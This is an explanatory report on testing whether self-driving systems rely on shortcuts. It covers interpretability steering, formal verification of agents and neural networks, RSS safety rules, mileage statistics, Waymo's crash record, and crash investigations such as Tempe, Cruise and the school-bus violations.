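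They then tried steering, which means adding a probe's weights to a model's activations, or subtracting them, while the model describes an image. In one example, a model had described a person crossing a rural road with a red barn. After they steered it towards "no person", its description left out the person but still included the barn. In other descriptions, steering changed one pedestrian into two, or a truck's left indicator into its right. Steering did not work for the direction a pedestrian was facing, which the probes had also detected poorly.

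Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that steering mainly changed the targeted concept and left the rest of the description accurate. But in the rural example, the stop sign also became a yield sign, which would matter a great deal for driving. A tester should therefore repeat the intervention with an unrelated direction of the same size, to check that the model doesn't respond the same way to any large disturbance.

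Steering also shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the network normally relies on it. Activation patching is a more realistic intervention, in which the tester runs the network on matching images with and without a pedestrian, then copies activations from the second run into the first. If the network no longer brakes, the replaced activations carried information it was using. If it still brakes, the information may have reached the decision by another route. In Alpamayo, for example, the component that plans the path can read many of the language model's stored values, so changing one layer may not be enough.

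### Steering a system while it acts

The study by Theodoridis and colleagues measured what models wrote about still images, not how they drove. Research on robots comes closer to testing actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) looked for internal directions that correspond to words about speed and direction, and changed them while the models ran. It reports that changing them affected which actions the models chose and required no retraining.

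Steering a network by a fixed amount can be wrong for part of a task. For example, a constant upward push would help a robot arm clear an obstacle but interfere when the arm has to come down to close a door. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained a controller that adjusts the strength of the steering during the task. In one example, the arm moved higher than it did without steering, placed its object and still closed the door. This shows that steering can work in closed loop, at least for a robot arm.

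A robot arm's success is weak evidence that a car brakes for the right reason. In closed-loop driving, *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that inserting reasoning about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 travel 20.1 metres less over 5.9 seconds, but the experiment edited the model's text instead of its activations.

To apply the method to the crossing, a tester could simulate a pedestrian with no car ahead and suppress the network's internal signal for her from the start of the run. The tester would compare this with a normal run and a control run that suppresses an unrelated signal. If the car fails to stop only when the pedestrian signal is suppressed, its braking depends on that signal. If it stops in all three runs, the car may not use that signal, or the network may have another route to the decision. Removing the pedestrian from the scene would help distinguish these explanations.

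## Mathematical proof of decisions

An autonomous car may break the speed limit because it is wrong about the limit, or because it believes that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) uses this example to argue that certifying a system sometimes requires considering why it acted as well as what it did. If a neural network makes the decision, engineers have to find the reason by experiment, and the results hold only for the scenes they tested. If engineers instead write the system's reasons explicitly into its program, a computer can prove what reason the system has for a choice in every possible run.

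### Agents built from beliefs, goals and plans

One such program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which keeps explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is just an entry in a list, such as "path blocked", and it may be false. A goal is something the agent is trying to achieve. A plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and actions to take. For the crossing, an engineer might write two plans:

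| Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The belief "path blocked" appears | The agent still has the belief | Brake |
| The belief "path blocked" disappears | The car has not reached its destination | Drive on |

A separate perception module adds and removes the belief, and ordinary control software works the brakes.

Engineers can check the agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. It gives the agent one combination of sensor reports, follows what the agent does, then goes back and tries a different combination. An agent that receives four yes-or-no reports has 16 possible combinations at each moment, or 16³ = 4,096 sequences over three moments. But many sequences lead to the same beliefs, goals and plans, and the checker needs to explore each such state only once. If the number of states is finite, the checker can cover runs of any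 length.

For the agent at the crossing, the property to prove would be

□(brake → B blocked),

where □ means "at all times" and B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent chooses to brake, it believes the path is blocked.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, proved a property of this form for an adaptive cruise control agent. The agent's goal was to drive at the speed limit, and it could receive four reports: the gap to the car ahead is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. They proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. The proof covers every combination of reports, including that the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor might produce. They also proved that a version that could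 overtake changes lane only when it believes this is safe.

The matching claim about braking, that the agent brakes only when it believes the gap is unsafe, would be false because the agent also brakes whenever the driver does. A model checker would find a run in which the driver brakes on a clear road. Engineers would have to prove the weaker property that whenever the agent brakes, it believes either that the gap is unsafe or that the driver is braking. A tester who tried only dangerous gaps would miss this exception.

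An agent that never accelerates also satisfies the property that Dennis and colleagues proved. Engineers therefore need to prove both that the agent avoids actions it believes are unsafe and that it eventually does something useful.

The model checker that Dennis and colleagues used runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified copy. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same tool for robots and notes that the checking doesn't slow the robot down because it happens before the robot operates. But the checking is slow. For an agent directing four satellites, one property took Dennis and colleagues over an hour to check, although there were only 3,333 states. Each additional yes-or-no report doubles the number of possible combinations of reports.

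### A sound choice based on a false belief

A proof of this kind establishes why the agent brakes, but not whether the path is really blocked. Suppose the perception module adds the belief "path blocked" only when it detects brake lights. The agent still brakes only when it believes the path is blocked, so the proof is correct. But if a pedestrian steps into the road with no car ahead, the module doesn't add the belief and the car doesn't brake. The shortcut is in the perception module, which the proof doesn't cover.

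Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They acknowledge that their cruise control proof assumes other software calculates the safe gap correctly.

Dennis and colleagues also show how to use proofs about a system's beliefs to prove facts about the world, by adding assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it has detected a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still, and proved from these assumptions and the first result that the robot will find the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could move to a square the robot has already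 searched.

The equivalent assumption for the car is that the perception module adds the belief "path blocked" whenever a pedestrian is in the way. Testers can check this by editing pedestrians and brake lights out of images, as in the earlier experiments. They would only need to test the perception module, because the proof already covers what the agent does with the belief.

### Proofs about neural networks

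The perception module is usually a neural network, which has no list of plans to check. The most common kind of proof about a network is that small changes to an input don't change its answer. If the network assigns an image *x* to class *c*, the property is

*f*_c(*x′*) > *f*_j(*x′*) for every other class *j* and every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*,

where *f*_c is the network's score for class *c* and *xᵢ* is one of the numbers that make up the image. Researchers call this local robustness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, *ε* = 1/255 allows each number to change by one step in an ordinary digital image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each of which can go up, go down or stay the same. That makes 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can test them all.

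Verification tools calculate limits on a network's output. Suppose a tiny network receives a number *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the car brakes if the network's score is above 0.35. The score is *u* − *v*, where *u* = max(0, *p*) and *v* = max(0, *p* − 0.5). Then *u* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *v* is between 0 and 0.1, so the score must be between 0.3 and 0.6. These limits don't prove that the car brakes, because the lower limit of 0.3 is below 0.35.

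However, a score of 0.3 would need the smallest *u* and the largest *v*, which can't occur together. The tool can split the range in two to account for this. If *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *u* is at least 0.4 and *v* is 0. If *p* is between 0.5 and 0.6, *u* is at least 0.5 and *v* is at most 0.1. The score is at least 0.4 in both halves, so the car brakes for every *p* in the range. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools have converged on a more precise version of this method. A large network can require a huge number of splits.

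The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, giving 186 combinations of network and property to check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

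These properties can be more informative than local robustness. Because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, a property can cover a whole region of flight situations instead of tiny variations on one example.

### How large the networks are

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. These are a few of the networks:

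| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Classifiers for small images with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, is about 70 times smaller than the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. It also accounts for only 18 of the problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The vision transformers are more relevant, because language models usually have the same basic design. But the team that supplied them had made them shallow and narrow so that tools could verify them, and the transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

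α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. In the main part of the 2025 competition, it solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. These counts don't indicate how often verification would succeed on an ordinary network, because the teams that supplied the problems often removed the easy ones and had trained some of the networks to be easier to verify.

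The tools can also be wrong. In 2025, three of the seven tools each gave between 2 and 55 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a counterexample. The tool with 55, SobolBox, relies partly on sampling, and its "proofs" are not claimed to be certain. To catch false proofs, the competition includes networks with hidden counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools such as vibecheck, which a team built in two months with an AI coding agent and which came second in 2026.

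Another problem is that most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them, and different hardware can round differently. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026, but acknowledge that a result very close to the limit can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

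### How a watermark passes the proof

A network can be locally robust and still rely on a shortcut. For example, a simplified version of the horse classifier that used a source tag in the corner of the photograph could calculate the average brightness *w* of that corner and answer "horse" if *w* is above 0.5. In a photograph with a bright tag, *w* is 0.9. If no pixel changes by more than 1/255, *w* stays above 0.89, so the answer is "horse" for every such image. This proves that the classifier is locally robust for that photograph, but it would also answer "horse" for a Ferrari with the same tag.

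This classifier would pass even with *ε* = 0.3, because *w* could fall only to 0.6. A classifier that recognises horses by their shape could easily do worse, since small changes all over the image can add up. The proof doesn't reveal the shortcut because removing the tag would change some pixels by far more than *ε*. Similarly, a car that responds only to brake lights could pass a local robustness proof at the crossing, because removing the pedestrian or the brake lights is too large a change for the proof to cover.

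Verifying a different property would expose the classifier's reliance on the watermark. Engineers could hold the rest of the photograph fixed, let every pixel in the corner take any value from 0 to 1, and require the answer to remain "horse". The classifier fails because a dark corner makes *w* zero, while a classifier that uses the animal's shape could pass. This intervention covers every possible content of the corner, but engineers must already suspect that the classifier relies on it.

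For driving, it would be better to prove that the car brakes for every image of a pedestrian in its path, but nobody has a formula that defines those images. One partial solution is an image generator. A set of networks in the competition joins a generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle. The generator draws the vehicle at a requested distance and uses four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of these five numbers within a small range.

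A generator with separate controls for pedestrians and brake lights would let engineers try to prove that the car brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the lights are on. The proof would hold only for images the generator can produce, and the competition images are at most 64 pixels wide.

Another option is to compare two runs of the same network. The competition's new specification language, released in 2026, can express such comparisons, which the old one could not. Engineers could use it to require that adding a pedestrian never lowers the braking score. They would still need to describe precisely how adding a pedestrian changes the network's input.

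### A simple checker for a complex planner

Engineers can also leave the complex planner unproven and put a simple checker between it and the car's controls. The checker overrides any path the planner proposes that would break a safety rule. If engineers prove that the rule is safe and that the checker enforces it, the planner can't make the car break the rule, whatever shortcuts it uses.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules from Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no rule can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic can't prevent other cars from driving into it.

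One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula as

*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

where *vᵣ* and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *B*. The rear car keeps accelerating at *a* until it responds, then brakes at *b*, the least braking it promises to apply.

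Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car before it responds: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 21 metres a second: 21²/(2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| Front car braking from 20 metres a second: 20²/(2 × 8) | 25 m |
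| Minimum distance: 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 | About 40.4 m |

Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, a checker makes the car brake if the gap to another car is less than the minimum safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, where both cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

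The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the minimum distance rises to about 58.8 metres, so a car keeping 40.4 metres away would be about 18 metres too close. If engineers assumed very weak braking everywhere, the car would leave very large gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overcautious driving because it would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and they leave the values to discussion with regulators.

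The checker also depends on perception. For a stationary object in the road, the front speed is zero, and the formula gives a distance of about 20.4 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres a second. A checker using this distance could make the car brake for a pedestrian even if the planner ignored her, but only if the perception module detected her. If the module responds only to brake lights, it won't detect her, and the checker will approve the planner's path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors, and propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object. Two systems trained on the same recordings might share a shortcut, so testers would also need to check that they don't fail in the same scenes.

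### The gap between the specification and the road

A proof shows only that a model of the system and its surroundings meets a specification. A correct proof can therefore be useless if the specification leaves out something important, or if the model assumes dry roads and the road is wet.

But a proof can still rule out a whole class of errors. The cruise control proof shows that no sequence of reports can make the agent accelerate while it believes the gap is unsafe, which even a million test drives could not establish. A proof also makes it easier to tell which assumptions still need testing, so it is valuable as part of a wider argument for safety.

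The hardest remaining problems are about deciding what to prove. Leahy and colleagues, in a 2024 paper for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, name uncertainty and context as the two main challenges. Engineers can't model what nobody has anticipated, and a system's surroundings can change after they verify the system. Context includes the legal, ethical and social expectations that apply to a decision, which engineers have traditionally handled during design rather than verified.

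Proving that a system meets even a simple numerical target takes a lot of work. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers would have to turn this target into requirements for the sensors, the planner and the brakes, and then show that meeting these requirements together achieves it. Leahy and colleagues also call for new ways to verify planners and their internal models, and consider it an unsolved problem to verify decisions that depend on opaque AI components.

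It is also hard to know what a system should do when it can no longer meet its specification. Suppose worn brakes slow a car by only 3 metres per second squared instead of the 4 that its safe distance assumes. Software can detect this while the car is driving, but engineers still have to decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. They have to specify the right response to each such failure and verify that response too.

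## Accident rates and crash investigations

A long record on public roads includes situations that no engineer thought to specify or test. It also measures how often the cars hurt someone, which is what most people care about. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that comparing a fleet's death rate with human drivers' takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2013, American road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving fleet has exactly this death rate, *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Once *n* is large enough to make that chance 5%, a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death has shown with 95% confidence that its rate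 is no worse than *F*. This happens at

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F* ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

These figures assume a nearly perfect fleet. If the fleet's true death rate *λ* is only a little below the human rate *H*, the distance needed is much greater:

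*n* = *λ*((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))².

The two numbers in the numerator set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting the difference at 80%. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, *n* is over 11 billion miles. A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles. With a fifth of the human death rate, it would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows at most two deaths in 578 million miles.

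Counting more common events also reduces the number of miles needed. Kalra and Paddock's figures for a fleet with no failures fall to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most of them from being fatal. This works if the fleet's crashes are about as dangerous as those of human drivers. A fleet that rarely had minor collisions but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian would look safer than it was.

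Simulator and track tests can also reduce the number of road miles needed. Suppose they lead an assessor to expect half the human death rate *F*, with a lot of uncertainty. She might give each possible rate *λ* a probability density proportional to e^(−*λ*/*μ*), where *μ* = *F*/2. After *n* miles without a death, the density is proportional to e^(−*λ*(*n* + 1/*μ*)). The tests therefore count as 1/*μ*, or about 183 million, miles without a death, and she needs 91 million more to be 95% sure that the car's rate is below *F*. If the tests had led her to expect twice the human rate, they would count as 46 million miles, and she would need 229 million more. But this reduction is only as reliable as the tests. A simulator that never showed a pedestrian without a car ahead would make a car that responds only to brake lights look safer than it is.

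Software updates have the opposite effect, because the miles before an update were driven by a different version of the software. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles take over 16 months, so a company that updates its software more often than that will never complete the test on one version. Discarding all the earlier miles after a small update would be excessive, but keeping them all assumes that the update introduced no new fault. How many should count depends on how the update changed the car's decision-making, which mileage doesn't measure.

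### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, comes from Waymo's own research programme and covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* adds that there were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

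Waymo's website now reports data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals account only for chance and assume that the figures for human drivers are exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
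|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

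The last row is the most relevant to shortcuts. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is smallest. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include human drivers running into a Waymo from behind. Some of those drivers may not have been paying attention, but a car that brakes unnecessarily, as the brake-light car does when a distant car brakes lightly, would also cause such crashes. The table doesn't separate these two causes.

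Waymo supplies the mileage and the crash reports. It must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, even if the only damage is a scratch. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

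Empty cars may also bias the comparison, since they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. However, the rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% lower, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Critics add that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Injury claims were still 90% lower, compared with 92% lower when the study included all cars. The comparison with recent models accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers.

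Waymo's crash figures combine all its software versions, but comparing two editions of the figures gives a rough idea of how the newest versions perform. The earlier edition covers 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, and implies about 122 injury crashes. Subtracting these from the later edition's total leaves about 61 in the next 100 million miles, or 0.6 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. The later edition also added Atlanta. The number of serious crashes stayed at about three, perhaps partly because Waymo needs police reports to classify them and some arrive late.

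Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's vehicles with human drivers, using 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, though, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo didn't open its Austin service to the public until 2025, so this figure is probably based on few miles. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the study supports Waymo's newest results but doesn't verify them. The institute's president, David Harkey, has warned that current data collection isn't good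 enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes con lesiones* (2026).

None of this establishes Waymo's death rate. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him and drove off. A national death rate that includes rural roads and freeways is also the wrong standard for a city taxi. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

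### The death in Tempe

Crash investigators can read a car's logs to see what its software had concluded at each moment, which a crash rate can't show. The most detailed public example is still the investigation into the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, published its findings in 2019.

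| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
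| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, which was plenty of time to stop. At 44 miles an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in that time, and it can brake to a stop in about 28 metres at 7 metres per second squared. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

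The software also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When it detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms. By then it was too late to avoid her. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause.

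This was mostly a fault of design, and nothing in the investigation suggests that a network had learned a shortcut from its training data. The engineers' assumption that people cross at crossings had the same effect as a learned shortcut, since it is usually true but fails when somebody crosses elsewhere. However, an investigator could find the assumption by reading the design and the logs. If a network had learned it from recordings, finding it would have required experiments, such as moving a pedestrian away from the crossing in otherwise identical scenes.

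Uber later ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This test shows that the revision would have worked that night, but not that it would work in every similar situation.

### The dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

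Cruise's recall filing and an inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, explain why. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of the woman. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which makes sense in that situation. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the data for the inquiry, found that the woman's legs were in a side camera's view the whole time.

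The car therefore pulled over by applying a reasonable rule to a wrong classification of the collision. A proof that the car pulls over only when it classifies a collision as minor would have been correct but useless here. The faults were that the car misperceived the collision and had no check for a person underneath. The published findings don't show whether a learned shortcut contributed to the misclassification. To find out, testers would have to vary the person's position and the force of the impact separately in a simulator.

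*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, but no crash rate would have revealed this fault, which appeared only when someone ended up under the car. The case also shows how much crash records depend on honest reporting. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone relying on that report would have recorded only a crash that a human driver started.

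### School buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly failed to do this in Atlanta and Austin, and NHTSA began investigating that October. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct the software. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing the correction on 17 November.

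The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The Austin district's lawyer wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the day, but Waymo refused.

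On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

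"A majority" could even be consistent with a large improvement, because the period after the correction was much longer. Suppose the first count covered 12 school weeks and the second 30, and the correction halved weekly violations. Then there would be 15 violations after the correction for every 12 before it, or 56% of the total. NHTSA would need to publish the counts and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. Waymo claims that it does better around school buses than people do, and the Austin district has recorded over 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Nobody outside the company can check the claim without the number of encounters.

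The public findings explain the car's decision in only one case. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) describes it using the NTSB's preliminary report. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote employee in Michigan, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly before it received the false answer, so a shortcut in the driving network did not cause that violation. The designers had allowed one person's mistake to override what the car's sensors could show.

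The other violations may have had different causes. Waymo told reporters that it had met the district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*), which suggests that the company suspected a problem with recognising the signals. Several faults would look the same from a camera on the bus, and each needs a different test.

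| Possible fault | Test on a recording or in a simulator |
|---|---|
| The car recognises only some patterns of flashing lights | Change the pattern and keep the stop arm out |
| The car copies other drivers who pass the bus | Remove the other drivers |
| The car treats the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle once it has stopped behind it | Keep the signals on and vary how long the car has been waiting |
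| The car trusts a wrong answer from a person | Force the answer "No" with the stop arm clearly visible |

The first two could be learned shortcuts, and the third could be a missing rule. The fourth is a fault in how the car and its human helpers work together. Correcting any one of them would leave the others in place, which may be one reason violations continued after the recall.

### A child in Santa Monica, and other cases from 2026

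On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between vehicles. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

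If these figures are right, the emergency braking was excellent and shows no sign of a shortcut. But the human driver in the comparison starts at the same speed, and a careful person might already have slowed down near a school with children about. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started at about 16 miles an hour would have stopped just before reaching her. The important decision may have been the choice of speed several seconds earlier. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, which is a question about the specification.

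Other faults had little or no effect on the injury figures, and a record of crashes alone would not have included them. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities because its cars needed to handle construction sites better. No Waymo had been in a reported crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. The school-bus violations caused no collisions either.

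### Whether a good record is enough

Some people would say that a good enough safety record makes evidence about reasoning unnecessary. If a fleet injures 82% fewer people, it hardly matters to them whether it detects pedestrians the way its designers intended. We let people drive without understanding their brains, and insurers set premiums largely by what happens on the road. Human drivers also keep killing people while we wait for better explanations. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, called widespread deployment the true test and warned that overly strict standards might prevent it from ever happening.

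This argument is stronger than it was in 2016. The record measures outcomes and also rules out some bad ways of driving. A car that responded only to brake lights would soon hit pedestrians who stepped out with no car ahead, so it could not have injured only 7 where human drivers would have injured 93. The record covers more real streets than any laboratory test, and it includes hazards that nobody anticipated, as often as they occur.

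But the crash record is less useful for detecting rarer faults. Waymo's fleet had 183 crashes, but with the same true injury rate it could easily have had 25 more or fewer by chance, so the total would not reveal a shortcut that caused five of them. Crash counts are even less useful for detecting cars that illegally pass school buses, because a car can do so a hundred times without hitting anyone. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even if no child is there, because the law treats a dangerous way of driving as a fault in itself.

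The evidence about new cities is more mixed. Waymo's injury rate ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, while the rate for human drivers ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. The size of the reduction therefore depends more on a city's human drivers than on Waymo's cars. Waymo's steady rate is a reason to expect similar results in similar cities, but it gives little reason to expect them in heavy snow, which none of the five cities gets. A shortcut that depends on dry, visible lane markings could have worked for all 271 million miles.

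Faults shared by a whole fleet also make a past record less reassuring. Human drivers have different bad habits, which change slowly and rarely cause trouble all at once, but an update can give 4,000 Waymos the same fault overnight. The fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day, so an update that caused one extra injury every 100,000 miles would injure five or six more people a day until someone noticed. A calculation that treats every mile as independent doesn't account for a single weakness affecting many cars at once, as happened in the power failure.

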